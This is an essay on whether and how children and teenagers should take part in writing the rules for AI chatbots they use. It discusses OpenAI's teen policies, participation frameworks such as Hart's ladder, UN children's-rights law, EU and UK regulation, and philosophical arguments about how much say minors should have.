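# Involving children and adolescents in setting the rules for AI they use

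## Who writes the rules for AI that minors use

Adults wrote the rules for the AI systems that minors use. (A minor, or child, here means anyone under 18, as in the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child.) Some of these rules limit what a chatbot will do for a 14-year-old. Others set a minimum age, ban chatbots from an exam, or require a company to ask a parent first. Whether minors should help write such rules, and how they could, is a question about participation, which means taking part in a decision in a way that can affect its outcome. A teenager who fills in a questionnaire about chatbots has not participated in this sense, and neither has one whose conversations a company analyses to see where its safeguards fail.

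The rules affect many minors, though estimates of how many vary widely. UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents*, published in June 2026, draws on household surveys of about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each of ten countries, including Brazil, Jordan, Pakistan and Serbia. On average, 38% had used AI at least once, with national figures ranging from 18% to 50%. Among users, 60% had used it for homework, 47% to find information and 11% for advice about things that worried them. The surveys ended in early 2025, so the figures are probably higher now. For the United States, UNICEF cites a Pew Research Center survey, published in February 2026, in which 64% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used AI chatbots. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, reported in 2026 that nine in ten tweens and teens use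 AI, about a quarter use it daily, and 37% have used it to discuss their feelings or personal problems. The surveys differ in country, year, age range and wording, so the difference between 11% and 37% does not show a trend.

Only 12% of the parents and caregivers UNICEF surveyed had ever used AI, less than a third of the rate among the children. So in many homes, the person who sets the rules for AI has never used it. This doesn't show that children are better judges of the risks. When UNICEF asked the children what worried them, 34% named scams, 32% false information, 26% fake sexual images and 15% bad advice. Parents named the same worries in the same order, each a little more often. UNICEF concluded that children are concerned about AI "but perhaps not enough". That may well be right, but adults chose the questions and interpreted the answers.

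### Four layers of rules

A rule about how a chatbot treats a 15-year-old can belong to any of four layers. Different people write each layer, so a teenager who wanted to change a rule would first have to find out who wrote it.

The layer closest to the model is the behaviour policy, a written statement of how the model should respond. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, calls its policy the Model Spec, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), ranks root-level rules above defaults, which users or developers can override. One rule in this layer is that the model must not play a teenager's romantic partner.

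OpenAI concedes in the same document that model behaviour alone cannot deal with every risk. The second layer, product settings and age limits, covers some of what remains. These belong to the service around the model, so a 16-year-old and a 19-year-old could use the same model and still have different products. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes software that estimates each user's age and moves anyone who appears to be under 18 into a separate teen version. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set Quiet Hours, and either the parent or the teenager can choose Study Hours, when the chatbot guides the user through a problem by default.

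Schools write the third layer of rules. A typical school rule lets pupils use a chatbot to plan an essay but not to draft it, or allows only accounts that the school manages. Pupils must follow the school's rule even if the product allows more. OpenAI says educators should stay in control of AI in classrooms, and it offers districts a separate service, ChatGPT for Teachers, that lets them manage access.

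The fourth layer is law. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from a child under 13, which is the main reason so many services set 13 as their minimum age. Newer laws also regulate the conversation itself. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires companies that run companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. ChatGPT's teen version has break reminders too, so the same kind of rule can be both a company's setting and a law. Companies also try to influence the law. OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) proposes an international institute for youth AI safety and argues that the responsibility should not fall mainly on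 parents or young people.

Minors have little formal power over any of the four. They cannot vote for most legislators, but bills go through public debate, and a pupil can go to the head teacher. A company's behaviour policy is harder for them to influence, because the company can revise it in weeks without having to hold a hearing, and applies it in many countries at once. Minors have a say in it only if the company arranges one.

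### How OpenAI wrote its rules for teenagers

OpenAI makes a good test case because it publishes its behaviour policy and has written part of it specifically for teenagers. It added that part, the Under-18 Principles, in December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the principles cover users aged 13 to 17 and rest on four commitments:

- Teen safety comes first, even where it conflicts with other goals.
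- The model should promote real-world support, by encouraging offline relationships and trusted sources of help.
- It should treat teens like teens, without condescension and without treating them as adults.
- It should be transparent and set clear expectations.

The first commitment has the most effect. The rest of the Model Spec still applies to teenagers, including the principle of intellectual freedom. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* set out that principle in February 2025, saying that AI should let people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. When that freedom conflicts with a teenager's safety, the model should lean towards safety.

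OpenAI then says the model should take extra care with suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and body image, drugs and dangerous stunts, explicit or graphic material, romantic or sexual roleplay, and teenagers' requests for help hiding unsafe behaviour. When these topics come up, the model should set stronger limits, offer safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to seek help offline. If the risk is imminent, it should urge the teenager to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

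Teenagers could reasonably dispute or improve some of this. For example, a model that refuses to help a 16-year-old hide drug use from a parent will sometimes protect that teenager, but another 16-year-old may have good reason to fear the parent's reaction, and the same rule could discourage them from asking at all. The case for consulting teenagers is even clearer for the third commitment, which depends on what sounds condescending to a 15-year-old.

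OpenAI credits only adult professionals. It showed the principles in advance to outside experts and names the American Psychological Association (APA), which reviewed an early draft. The APA's chief executive, Arthur Evans, contributed a statement recommending that trusted adults thoroughly supervise and discuss young people's experiences with AI. For its wider work on teen safety, OpenAI also cites a network of physicians and an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which it set up in October 2025. It promises to refine the principles based on new research, expert input and "real-world use". Such use is the closest the announcement comes to giving teenagers a role, and all users contribute to it without knowing.

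In early 2025, OpenAI ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules for the Model Spec, as it reported that February. The company therefore already had a way to have non-experts review draft rules, and it could have asked teenagers too. The December announcement mentions no similar exercise with them.

By the following summer, OpenAI was describing its methods more favourably. *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (July 2026) lists teens first among the groups with whom OpenAI works closely, and the company promises to continue "in collaboration with teens". The post names adult partners, again including the APA, along with the American Federation of Teachers, the Family Online Safety Institute and the violence-prevention organisation Moonshot, which advised on alerts to parents about violent threats. It includes a high-school student's account of how ChatGPT helped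 her reach the top of her class, but it names no youth group and does not describe how many teenagers took part in OpenAI's work, what they saw or what they changed.

ChatGPT for Teens, a product that applied the Under-18 Principles, followed on 18 August 2026. That October, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated it an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. OpenAI had tightened the principles when it launched the product. The earlier version called for extra care with romantic or sexualised roleplay. Under the revised version, the model should not use any romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. OpenAI attributes the protections to developmental science and expert guidance. It credits teachers, scientists and specialists in teaching methods for Study Mode, the step-by-step tutoring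 feature.

Teenagers are more visible in this announcement, but again as users. Three from Virginia had built a system that uses Wi-Fi signals to find survivors under rubble, and a student in Texas had used ChatGPT to help develop audio games for blind students that reached 200,000 people. It is a little odd that the announcement describes what these young people can do but no part for them in deciding how the product should treat them. They may have had one, since companies often leave user research out of their announcements, and OpenAI's general statement about working with teens could refer to a good deal of it. But outsiders cannot assess a role that nobody has described, and teenagers who were not involved cannot know whether anyone spoke for them.

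On 5 October, OpenAI held a forum in Washington on responsible AI for teenagers, which Langreo (2026) covered for the trade newspaper *Education Week* in *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures*. The listed panellists were professionals from the APA, the Center for Democracy & Technology, CodeAI and everyone.AI, and an OpenAI executive moderated. Two days later, OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* announced a teen AI council and support for Boston Children's Hospital to engage teenagers. The council is the first formal channel for teenagers in this sequence of announcements. It came almost ten months after the principles and seven weeks after the product, so any influence it has will be on revisions.

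Soon afterwards, on 29 October, OpenAI reorganised the whole Model Spec around five values. The model should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, support people's agency and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces these values as the basis for good judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the other main changes: new guidance on context and on supporting people's agency, an updated account of which instructions take priority, and the retirement of most detailed style rules. None of the listed changes concerns the Under-18 Principles. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, worked from a comparison of the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice, with the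 absolute prohibitions unchanged. The teen principles therefore probably stayed the same, though this is inferred from the lack of any reported change, and small changes of wording could have gone unnoticed.

Even if OpenAI did not change its December principles for users under 18, it changed the text around them, which also governs teenagers. The new Spec gives more weight to helping people understand, choose and act for themselves, while the December principles put safety ahead of other goals for anyone under 18. How much choice a 17-year-old keeps when the two conflict is a policy question, and OpenAI's employees answer it by default unless others are invited to take part. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. A teenager could reply, but few teenagers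 would find a long policy document, work out which parts concern minors and write to the company about them.

### Three scales for describing involvement

"Working with teens" can mean anything from including them in a photograph to giving them a veto. Researchers have three older schemes for distinguishing these kinds of involvement, two from the study of children's rights and one from software design.

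Roger Hart, an environmental psychologist, published the best known of them in 1992, in an essay for UNICEF called *Children's Participation*. Hart adapted a ladder that Sherry Arnstein had drawn in 1969 for citizens' power over city planning. It has eight rungs, from the bottom up:

1. Manipulation: adults use children to carry a message the children don't understand, or collect their ideas and never tell them what happened next.
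2. Decoration: children add appeal to a cause, and nobody pretends that it came from them.
3. Tokenism: children seem to have a voice but have little choice about the subject or how to speak about it.
4. Assigned but informed: adults give children a role, and the children know what it is for.
5. Consulted and informed: adults run the project, explain it, and take the children's opinions seriously.
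6. Adult-initiated, with decisions shared with children.
7. Child-initiated and child-directed.
8. Child-initiated, with decisions shared with adults.

Hart counted the first three rungs as non-participation. The standard example of tokenism is a panel for which adults pick articulate children but give them little preparation and no chance to consult the other children they supposedly represent. Hart's example of the fifth rung was the television company Nickelodeon, which showed children cheap versions of programme ideas, reworked them after the children's criticism, and showed them to the same children again. Hart wanted children to be able to choose to take part at the highest level they could manage, but did not think every project should aim for the top rung.

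The ladder ranks how much power children have. In a 2007 article, *"Voice" is not enough*, Laura Lundy, a scholar of children's rights in Belfast, set out what adults must provide to respect a child's right to be heard, which the Convention on the Rights of the Child guarantees. Children need space (an opportunity to form and express a view), voice (help in expressing it), an audience (someone who listens) and influence (the listener acts on the view where appropriate). Influence doesn't require that children get their way. All four must be present, so even a well-run workshop falls short of Lundy's standard if its findings never reach anyone who can act on them.

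Allison Druin, a computer scientist who designed technology with children at the University of Maryland, published a third scheme in 2002. It sorts children's roles by when they enter the design process and what they do there. As users, children work with a finished product while adults watch to learn how it affects them. As testers, they try prototypes before release. As informants, they contribute whenever the designers think it useful, possibly before there is anything to try. As design partners, they take part throughout, with the same standing as the adults though not the same skills. This last role is close to what people now call co-design.

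An example shows how the three differ. Suppose a company has built a homework reminder that detects when a pupil seems to want a finished answer and suggests working through the problem. Twelve 15-year-olds try a prototype at the office one afternoon and tell two researchers that the wording sounds like an accusation of cheating. The researchers write this up, the product team reads it, and the team alone decides what to do.

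Under Druin's scheme, the twelve are testers, whatever happens afterwards. To be informants, they would have had to join earlier, when they could still have told the company that the whole feature was a bad idea.

Hart's ladder depends more on how the company treats the teenagers. The afternoon would be on the fifth rung, "consulted and informed", if the company explained its purpose, took the complaint seriously and reported back. Hart would have put much the same afternoon on the bottom rung if the teenagers never heard back.

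Lundy's four parts cannot all be completed on the day of the session. The twelve had space and, if the researchers ran the session well, voice. They had an audience once the product team read the findings, a step a busy company can easily skip. Whether they had influence depends on what the team does next. If it changes the wording, they clearly did. If it keeps the wording, the answer depends on whether it weighed the complaint and can give the twelve a reason.

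In OpenAI's published account of how it made its Under-18 Principles, teenagers have Druin's first role, as users whose behaviour informs later revisions. The account describes no space for their views on the draft, so Lundy's other three parts don't apply. The student success stories come closest to Hart's second rung. The teen council could rank much higher on all three measures, depending on whether its members see rules while OpenAI can still change them and whether anyone at the company has to respond to what they say.

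## Children's right to be heard and what it requires of governments and companies

OpenAI can decide for itself whether it owes the members of its teen council an answer. Governments have less freedom, because almost all of them have ratified the 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Article 12 requires them to hear children on matters that affect them and to take their views seriously. The law in each jurisdiction determines whether any of these duties extend to a company that writes rules for a chatbot, and it differs between the EU, the UK and California.

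### Article 12, clause by clause

The standard reading of Article 12 comes from *General comment No. 12* (2009) by the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, the independent experts who monitor the Convention. The Committee's general comments explain how it interprets the Convention. They don't bind states as the Convention itself does, but courts and governments often treat them as authoritative.

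Article 12 opens with "States Parties shall assure", which puts the duty on governments. The Committee reads "shall assure" as leaving them no discretion, so a state must have some way of asking children for their views and must give those views due weight. Companies are not parties to the treaty, so the article doesn't bind them directly.

The right belongs to every child "capable of forming his or her own views". The Committee reads this to mean that adults must presume a child has that capacity, rather than make the child prove it, and that there is no minimum age. The child needs to know only enough about the subject to form a view. A 14-year-old who can't explain how a language model works can still have a view on whether it should alert a parent. States must also help children who have difficulty making themselves heard, such as disabled children and those who don't speak the majority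 language.

Groups of children also have the right to be heard, whether the group is a school class or all the children in a country. This matters for AI because a policy on how a system behaves applies to millions of teenagers rather than to one particular child.

Children must be able to speak "freely", which means that they may decline to take part and that adults must not pressure them or tell them what to say. The Committee adds that children need to know the options and the likely consequences beforehand. A survey would not meet this requirement if it asked teenagers to approve "age-appropriate safeguards" without telling them what the chatbot would refuse to do.

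The widest clause is "in all matters affecting the child". The drafters of the Convention considered and rejected a list of subjects, but they included the words "affecting the child" to make clear that they did not intend a general political mandate. The Committee accepts that limit but wants states to interpret it broadly. The clause clearly covers a rule about how chatbots treat users under 18. A company's general policy on medical questions is a harder case because it is written for everyone. But it also affects minors, and the Committee wants children heard on decisions that affect them even indirectly, so the clause arguably covers that policy too.

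Under the last clause of the paragraph, a child's views must be given "due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child", so listening alone is not enough. Age alone cannot determine that weight, because children of the same age differ in experience, information and support. The Committee concedes that maturity is difficult to define, but settles on the capacity to express views on an issue "in a reasonable and independent manner". Where a child can do that, the decision maker must treat the child's views as a significant factor. This is a duty to consider the child's views, not to give the child a vote or a veto, and a breach is hard to prove unless the decision maker must also explain the decision.

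The maturity test works better for a judge hearing one child than for a ministry reading 3,000 survey responses, because the ministry cannot assess each respondent's maturity. The Committee acknowledges that the assessment is harder when children speak as a group. It still tells states to hear them, but gives no method for weighing their views.

Article 12's second paragraph gives children the right to be heard in judicial and administrative proceedings, and the Committee's examples include suspension and expulsion from school. A pupil who faces exclusion for handing in an AI-written essay therefore has a right to be heard about the punishment. The Committee also recommends giving pupils a say in school rules through class councils, student councils and seats on school boards, where they can comment on policies and codes of behaviour. It wants legislation to guarantee these so that they don't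 depend on the goodwill of head teachers. It is far less specific about the other places where adults write rules about AI.

### Best interests and evolving capacities

Adults who restrict a chatbot for teenagers usually say they are acting in the teenagers' best interests. The phrase comes from Article 3 of the Convention, which makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in the actions of welfare institutions, courts, administrative authorities and legislatures. Other considerations can outweigh the child's interests. For adoption, the Convention uses the stronger phrase "the paramount consideration".

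The Committee sees no tension between Article 3, which protects children, and Article 12, which lets them speak. In its view, Article 3 sets the goal and Article 12 the method, so finding out what is best for children requires hearing them. An authority that decides what is good for teenagers without asking any has misapplied Article 3, even if it happens to decide well. This is probably the strongest legal argument for involving minors in AI rules, because protection is the usual reason for leaving them out, and on this reading protecting them requires asking them.

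Still, "no tension" is too simple a description when children want something that adults consider bad for them. UNICEF's *Children's Best Interests in Digital Policy and Practice* (2026) reports on 17 sessions in which 209 children in Brazil, India, Malaysia, Sierra Leone, Spain, Uganda and the United States used drawing, modelling and role-play to explore what their best interests online might be. Many first took the phrase to mean things that interested them, such as games, videos and friends, perhaps partly because it was hard to translate. Some included early access to a phone. Many of the adolescents also knew that platforms are designed to hold their attention (one Brazilian teenager compared TikTok to a shopping mall where you lose track of time), but they often still considered the experience good for them.

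The children were not a representative sample, and UNICEF doesn't claim they were. But their answers suggest a limit to what consulting children can settle. Children can tell adults what a feature is like to use and what they would lose without it, but someone still has to judge whether the enjoyment is worth the harm. Under the Convention, adults make that decision. How far minors are competent to make such judgements themselves is a separate dispute.

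Article 5 says states must respect parents' responsibility to guide a child in exercising the Convention's rights, in a way that fits the child's evolving capacities. Parents should give the child more say and less direction as the child matures. The Committee describes a gradual change from direction to reminders and advice, and later to an exchange on an equal footing, with no fixed age for any stage. Children have a right to this guidance, so Article 5 does not justify leaving a 13-year-old to use a chatbot without it.

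Product rules usually make cruder distinctions than this. OpenAI's Under-18 Principles treat everyone from 13 to 17 as one group. A fixed age band can be defensible as protection. The Committee welcomes fixed ages for consent to medical treatment, as long as the views of younger children who show the capacity are still taken into account. A single band is harder to justify in a consultation, because if the answers of 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds are merged into one "teen view", nobody can give either group the weight that its age and maturity call for.

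If a government is considering a law that would make chatbots alert parents when a teenager mentions self-harm, Article 3 requires it to look for the rule that serves teenagers best. Article 12 requires it to ask teenagers for their views, including those who would be afraid of the alert. Article 5 gives parents a claim to be involved, and that claim is stronger when the child is 13 than when the child is 17. Together, the three articles determine whom the government has to hear and what it should be able to explain afterwards, but not which law it should pass.

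### What a proper hearing involves

The Committee divides a hearing into five steps, which apply outside courtrooms too. For an education ministry that is drafting a rule on chatbots and homework, they would look roughly like this:

1. Preparation: the ministry tells pupils that they have a right to give their views, how and when they can do so, and what effect their views could have.
2. The hearing: an adult who is willing to listen talks with the pupils, without turning the conversation into an examination.
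3. Assessment of capacity: the ministry considers, case by case, whether the pupils can form reasonable and independent views on the subject.
4. Feedback: it tells them what it decided and how it took their views into account.
5. Complaints and remedies: pupils whom the ministry ignored can turn to an ombudsman or someone similar.

The feedback step makes it possible to check whether pupils' views were given "due weight", because an official who has to explain a decision to them can't easily pretend to have considered what they said. It also gives the pupils a chance to object or propose something else. Complaints go beyond the four parts of Lundy's model and are the hardest step to apply to companies, because a teenager who thinks a developer ignored young people when it wrote its behaviour policy has no obvious ombudsman to approach.

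The Committee lists nine further conditions for any process in which children take part. It must be transparent, voluntary, respectful, relevant, child-friendly, inclusive, supported by training, safe and accountable. To be relevant, a process must let children raise subjects of their own, so a company that only asked teenagers how to word its break reminders would fall short. To be accountable, it must include telling children how adults interpreted their views and, where necessary, letting them challenge the interpretation. UNICEF partly met this condition in its study of best interests, where a network of adolescents and young adults helped interpret what the 209 children had said. The Committee also wants participation to be a continuing process, so a single workshop before a launch is not enough.

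### From the treaty to the company

In 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child applied these principles to digital technology, including AI, in its *General comment No. 25*. It consulted 709 children in 28 countries for the document. The Committee says states should involve children when making laws and policies about the digital environment, and give their views due weight. States should also ensure that digital service providers "actively engage with children", with appropriate safeguards, and give children's views "due consideration" when developing products and services.

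That applies only indirectly to an AI company writing rules for a teen chatbot. The sentence addresses states, uses "should", and appears in a non-binding document. Its standard for companies is "due consideration", while states owe "due weight". Perhaps the drafters only wanted to avoid repeating a phrase, but a company's lawyers could argue that the difference matters.

The Committee wants states to require child rights impact assessments, which examine how a law or decision will affect children's rights, and to promote them among businesses. It also says that anyone who assesses children's best interests should be open about the criteria they use. It warns that online consultation must not be used to monitor children or collect their data, and that it must include children who lack the technology or the skills to use it.

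So the obligation reaches a company only if a state is bound by the treaty and passes a law that applies it to the company. A child cannot complain to the Committee about an AI developer. A separate protocol, in force since 2014, lets a child complain to the Committee about a state, but only if that state has accepted the protocol, and normally only after the child has tried the national courts.

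The Convention on the Rights of the Child does not bind the United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The US government signed it in 1995, but no president has sent it to the Senate for approval, and the United States is the only UN member state that has not ratified it. American companies must still obey the law of other countries where they offer their products. A European or British duty to consult minors could therefore influence a behaviour policy written in San Francisco, especially if the company prefers one policy for all its users.

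The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, call on companies to consult the groups their activities may affect. Several large technology companies say they follow these principles, but the commitment is voluntary, and teenagers cannot sue a company under the principles for failing to consult them.

### What binding law adds

The European Union is not a party to the Convention, though all its member states are. Its Charter of Fundamental Rights gives children a similar right to express their views. Article 28(1) of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms that minors can use to take appropriate and proportionate measures to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. The article contains no duty to consult minors.

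The recommendation to consult them comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025), which explain how the Commission will apply the article. It adopted them in July 2025. 5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025), by a charity that campaigns for children's rights online, finds children's participation in five places. Platforms should include children's perspectives when they:

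- review the risks of their service
- design and evaluate age restrictions and age checks
- test and adapt the systems that recommend content
- monitor and evaluate their protective measures

They should also foster a culture of child participation in how they design and run the service.

5Rights Foundation calls these "explicit requirements", but it acknowledges that the guidelines create no new obligations. "Recommendations" is more accurate, though they have some force. The European Commission has committed to using the guidelines as a benchmark when it judges whether platforms comply with Article 28(1), and this commitment limits its discretion. A platform doesn't break the law merely by failing to consult minors, but that failure would probably make poor protections harder to defend. Following the guidelines doesn't guarantee compliance, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret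 the article authoritatively. The Commission consulted young people about the guidelines, including through focus groups with children in seven member states.

The bigger problem for AI is the guidelines' scope. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information and disseminates it to the public. A chatbot built into a social network can fall within the guidelines, and 5Rights Foundation notes that such tools should be designed for children's evolving capacities, be thoroughly assessed for risk before release and never switch on automatically. A stand-alone chatbot that answers one person in private is much harder to fit into the definition, so the EU's most detailed advice on consulting minors may not apply to the products whose behaviour policies matter most. Small companies are also exempt, unless the Commission has designated their platform as very large.

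British data protection law comes closer to requiring companies to consult children. Before a company in the UK uses personal data in a way likely to be high-risk, it must carry out an impact assessment and, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. (EU data protection law has the same clause.) The Age Appropriate Design Code, which the UK's data protection regulator issued in 2020, applies this to online services that children are likely to use, including chatbots. The regulator expects larger companies to consult children and parents in most cases. A company that considers consultation impossible or disproportionate should record its reasons and be ready to justify them.

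This amounts to a rule of "consult or explain". The regulator and the courts must take the Code into account, although breaking it is not unlawful in itself. The Code's main limitation is that it governs what companies do with children's data, and whether a chatbot may role-play as a 15-year-old's boyfriend is only partly a question about data.

The UK's firmest duty to consult children directly fell on the regulator that wrote the Code. Parliament required it to consult children, parents and child development experts first. Under the Online Safety Act of 2023, Ofcom, the communications regulator, must consult people who represent children's interests when it drafts codes of practice, and companies must assess the risks to children, but neither has to consult children themselves. Scotland made the Convention part of its own law in 2024, but the resulting duties apply to public authorities,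 not to companies.

California's Senate Bill 243 does not require companies to consult children or teenagers. It requires operators of companion chatbots to remind minors to take breaks, have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and take measures against sexually explicit content for minors. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law's chatbot safety rules are more direct than anything in the Commission's guidelines.

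### UNICEF's guidance and the gap between safety and participation

UNICEF has tried to explain what the Convention means for AI. Version 3.0 of its *Guidance on AI and children*, published in December 2025, sets out ten non-binding requirements for governments and businesses. *Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres* (Meng, 2026) summarises the guidance as resting on three foundations: protecting children, doing good for them, and participation that includes all children. Participation falls mainly under the eighth requirement, "Ensure inclusion of and for children". The same heading came second in the first draft (UNICEF, 2020). The new list begins with regulation, safety and privacy, although UNICEF doesn't present the order as a ranking.

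The first version of UNICEF's *Policy Guidance on AI for Children* had three foundations, one of which was that AI policies and systems should empower children to contribute to the development and use of AI. Five years later, UNICEF's *AI for children* describes children as still "largely excluded" from shaping the systems that affect them, especially where resources are scarce.

UNICEF changed how it involved children between versions of its guidance on AI for children. UN Innovation Network's *Launch of Draft Policy Guidance on AI for Children* describes the first draft as the product of a global consultation with experts, children and adolescents, and the draft had a section on what children think about AI. UNICEF then invited comments from children and others, and used them for version 2 in 2021. For version 3, UNICEF lists an expert advisory group, a consultation with civil society,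 governments and academics, peer review, and new evidence that included a study with children and caregivers in twelve countries. The study may well have reached more children than the earlier workshops. But UNICEF does not mention children commenting on the draft of version 3, so by its account they contributed mostly as research subjects. One member of the advisory group was a former UNICEF youth fellow, who may have brought a younger perspective.

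Research on children's rights and AI often claims that institutions put participation into practice less than safety, but the direct evidence for this is limited. Meng used three rule-based programs to score 353 sentences of UNICEF's Guidance 3.0 from 1 to 5, with higher scores for text that offered less evidence, vaguer mechanisms, unclear responsibilities or nothing to measure. Safety had the lowest score, at 3.66, and inclusion scored 4.40, a difference larger than the statistical uncertainty that Meng reports. However, transparency did worse than inclusion, at 4.50, and every requirement other than safety scored above 4.1, so participation did about as badly as the rest. The ranking also changes considerably when the four components are weighted differently. And the scores assess UNICEF's wording rather than what governments and companies do.

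*ChildAI-Gov* (Sigalapalli, Liang and Crivellaro, 2026) states that participation has been put into practice less fully than safety, citing a 2023 publication by 5Rights Foundation. The paper presents a system that scores the written policies of educational technology companies against British, EU and UNICEF rules on children's rights. It found relevant provisions on safety in all four of the frameworks it used. On autonomy, the category nearest to participation, it found three provisions in two frameworks, and therefore gave autonomy a lower weight. The scoring system is perhaps better evidence for the claim about participation than the citation is, because none of its five categories covers whether a company consulted children. A company could get full marks for respecting children's rights without having asked a child anything.

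The closest thing to evidence about practice comes from companies themselves. UNICEF's *From principles to practice* (2026) describes a workshop that UNICEF held in Geneva in July 2026 with 27 experts, including representatives of 14 businesses. The participants observed that regulators and companies often focus narrowly on child safety and neglect other rights, including participation. They accepted that children's voices matter in AI design and governance, but didn't know whether children should take part in testing, when to consult them, or which safeguards they would need. This was a single meeting of people interested enough to attend, and UNICEF published no names. Companies that care less about the subject are unlikely to be further ahead.

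Article 12 gives little support for consulting caregivers instead of children, or for replacing data from real children with synthetic (computer-generated) data. Some participants wondered whether these options could reduce the risks. A parent can speak for a child in formal proceedings, but the Committee insists that the parent convey the child's own views, and it warns that the parent's and child's interests may conflict. Synthetic data contains no views that any particular child has chosen to express.

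## Arguments over how much say minors should have

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires governments to give children's views due weight, but it doesn't specify how much, and it leaves most companies free to give them none. How much say a 15-year-old should have over a chatbot's rules is therefore mostly a question of ethics and evidence. The disagreement is over how far a teenager's view should bind adults. Hardly anyone now argues that adults should ignore children altogether, and the proposals for teenagers to take part in AI policy still leave adults a large role.

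In *How Should Children Be Heard?* (2003), the philosopher Harry Brighouse distinguishes between authoritative and consultative views. A person's view is authoritative if it settles, for the purposes of the decision, what that person's interests are. For example, someone buying a bottle of water doesn't have to persuade the shopkeeper that water is good for them. A voter on the losing side of a referendum has also had an authoritative say, because nobody discounted the vote. A view is consultative if the person has a right to express it but the view alone isn't enough to justify acting on it, even when nobody else's interests are at stake. Brighouse thinks children's views should be consultative, and he reads Article 12 that way too.

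On this view, a company could ask a thousand teenagers whether its chatbot should alert parents about self-harm, hear a clear "no", and introduce the alert anyway if it honestly concluded that the alert would serve them better. Some philosophers think that gives children too little say. They argue that in decisions about a person's life, what that person wants should count in itself, and not only as evidence of what is good for them.

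### The case for participation

One argument for giving minors a say is that it is fair. People have a claim to a say in the rules they must live under, and minors, who must live under the rules for AI, don't lose that claim by being under 18. Fischer, Harrison and Figueroa (2026), in *AI Is Changing Teens' Lives*, want young people involved from setting the agenda to evaluating the finished policy. Fischer was a high-school senior at the time, and the other two work on youth mental health.

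The fairness argument also applies to adults, since they are subject to OpenAI's behaviour policy too and few of them had a say in it. To single out minors, the argument needs a further premise, that minors have fewer other ways to protect themselves. This seems true, because adults can vote for legislators who regulate the company and don't have to use the teen version of its product.

Brighouse answers the claim that being under 18 changes nothing by arguing that even a precocious child can reasonably be told to wait, because the state needs some general age rule and every child will eventually pass it. This is a good defence of a voting age, but it is weaker for chatbot rules. A company may rewrite its policy many times before a 13-year-old turns 18, and by then the rules for minors will no longer apply to them. The argument is also a reason to withhold the final decision from children,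 which is how Brighouse uses it, but not a reason to avoid asking for their views.

One argument for giving minors a say rests on what they know rather than on fairness. Good rules depend on facts about how teenagers use AI, and teenagers know some that adults often don't, so adults who leave them out will write worse rules. There is decent evidence that many parents have the wrong picture of what teenagers mostly do with AI. *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU* (Della Volpe, Arthur and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey for Common Sense Media of parents and teenagers in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. One in five parents believed that companionship was among teenagers' main uses of AI, but only 5% of teenagers said they used it for that. A third of parents believed the same of personal advice, and 18% of teenagers said they used it for that. By contrast, 39%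 of parents named looking things up as a main use, while 56% of teenagers said they did it. These figures compare parents' beliefs about teenagers in general with teenagers' reports of their own use, so they don't show how far off any parent's guess was. Some teenagers may also not want to admit that they use a chatbot for company.

Teenagers may also know how a rule will work in practice. A bill in New York would require companion chatbots to notify users that they are talking to an AI, much as California already does for minors. Many young people told Fischer and colleagues that such notices are easy to ignore. They suggested that chatbots instead nudge users towards other people and offline activities throughout the conversation. It is unclear whether this would work better, but it differs from the rule the legislators had thought of.

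Children's knowledge is uneven. Brighouse discusses a British survey in which children aged 7 to 14 in a deprived area ranked measures that might improve their lives. Safe, clean parks came near the top, along with stopping vicious dogs and school bullies. More teachers and smaller classes came last. The list was drawn from an earlier survey of children, and it didn't include housing, unemployment or poverty. The children identified problems they met every day but offered little about the causes. The same is probably true of AI. A 14-year-old can tell a company that everyone dismisses its break reminder without reading it, but is unlikely to know whether the company rewards its product team for longer conversations.

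A more awkward problem for the argument from knowledge is that it supports research on teenagers about as well as it supports participation. If companies lack only facts, a good survey would often provide them. Participation adds something when teenagers can object to the question or propose a rule that no adult had put on the questionnaire, as with the nudges.

A third argument is that teenagers can help adults write rules that other teenagers find reasonable and are therefore less likely to evade. Evasion matters because it may push teenagers towards worse products. Most of the young people Fischer and colleagues spoke to said that bans alone wouldn't work, since many would get past the age checks and might end up with less safe tools. This prediction is plausible, but it comes from a few dozen teenagers, and people who dislike a ban have a reason to predict that it will fail.

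When every pupil in a class helps write the rule on chatbots and homework, they may keep to it partly because they helped write it. A company can involve perhaps a few hundred of its millions of teenage users. The rest will see the rule as imposed on them, so participation will reduce evasion among them only if it produces a better rule.

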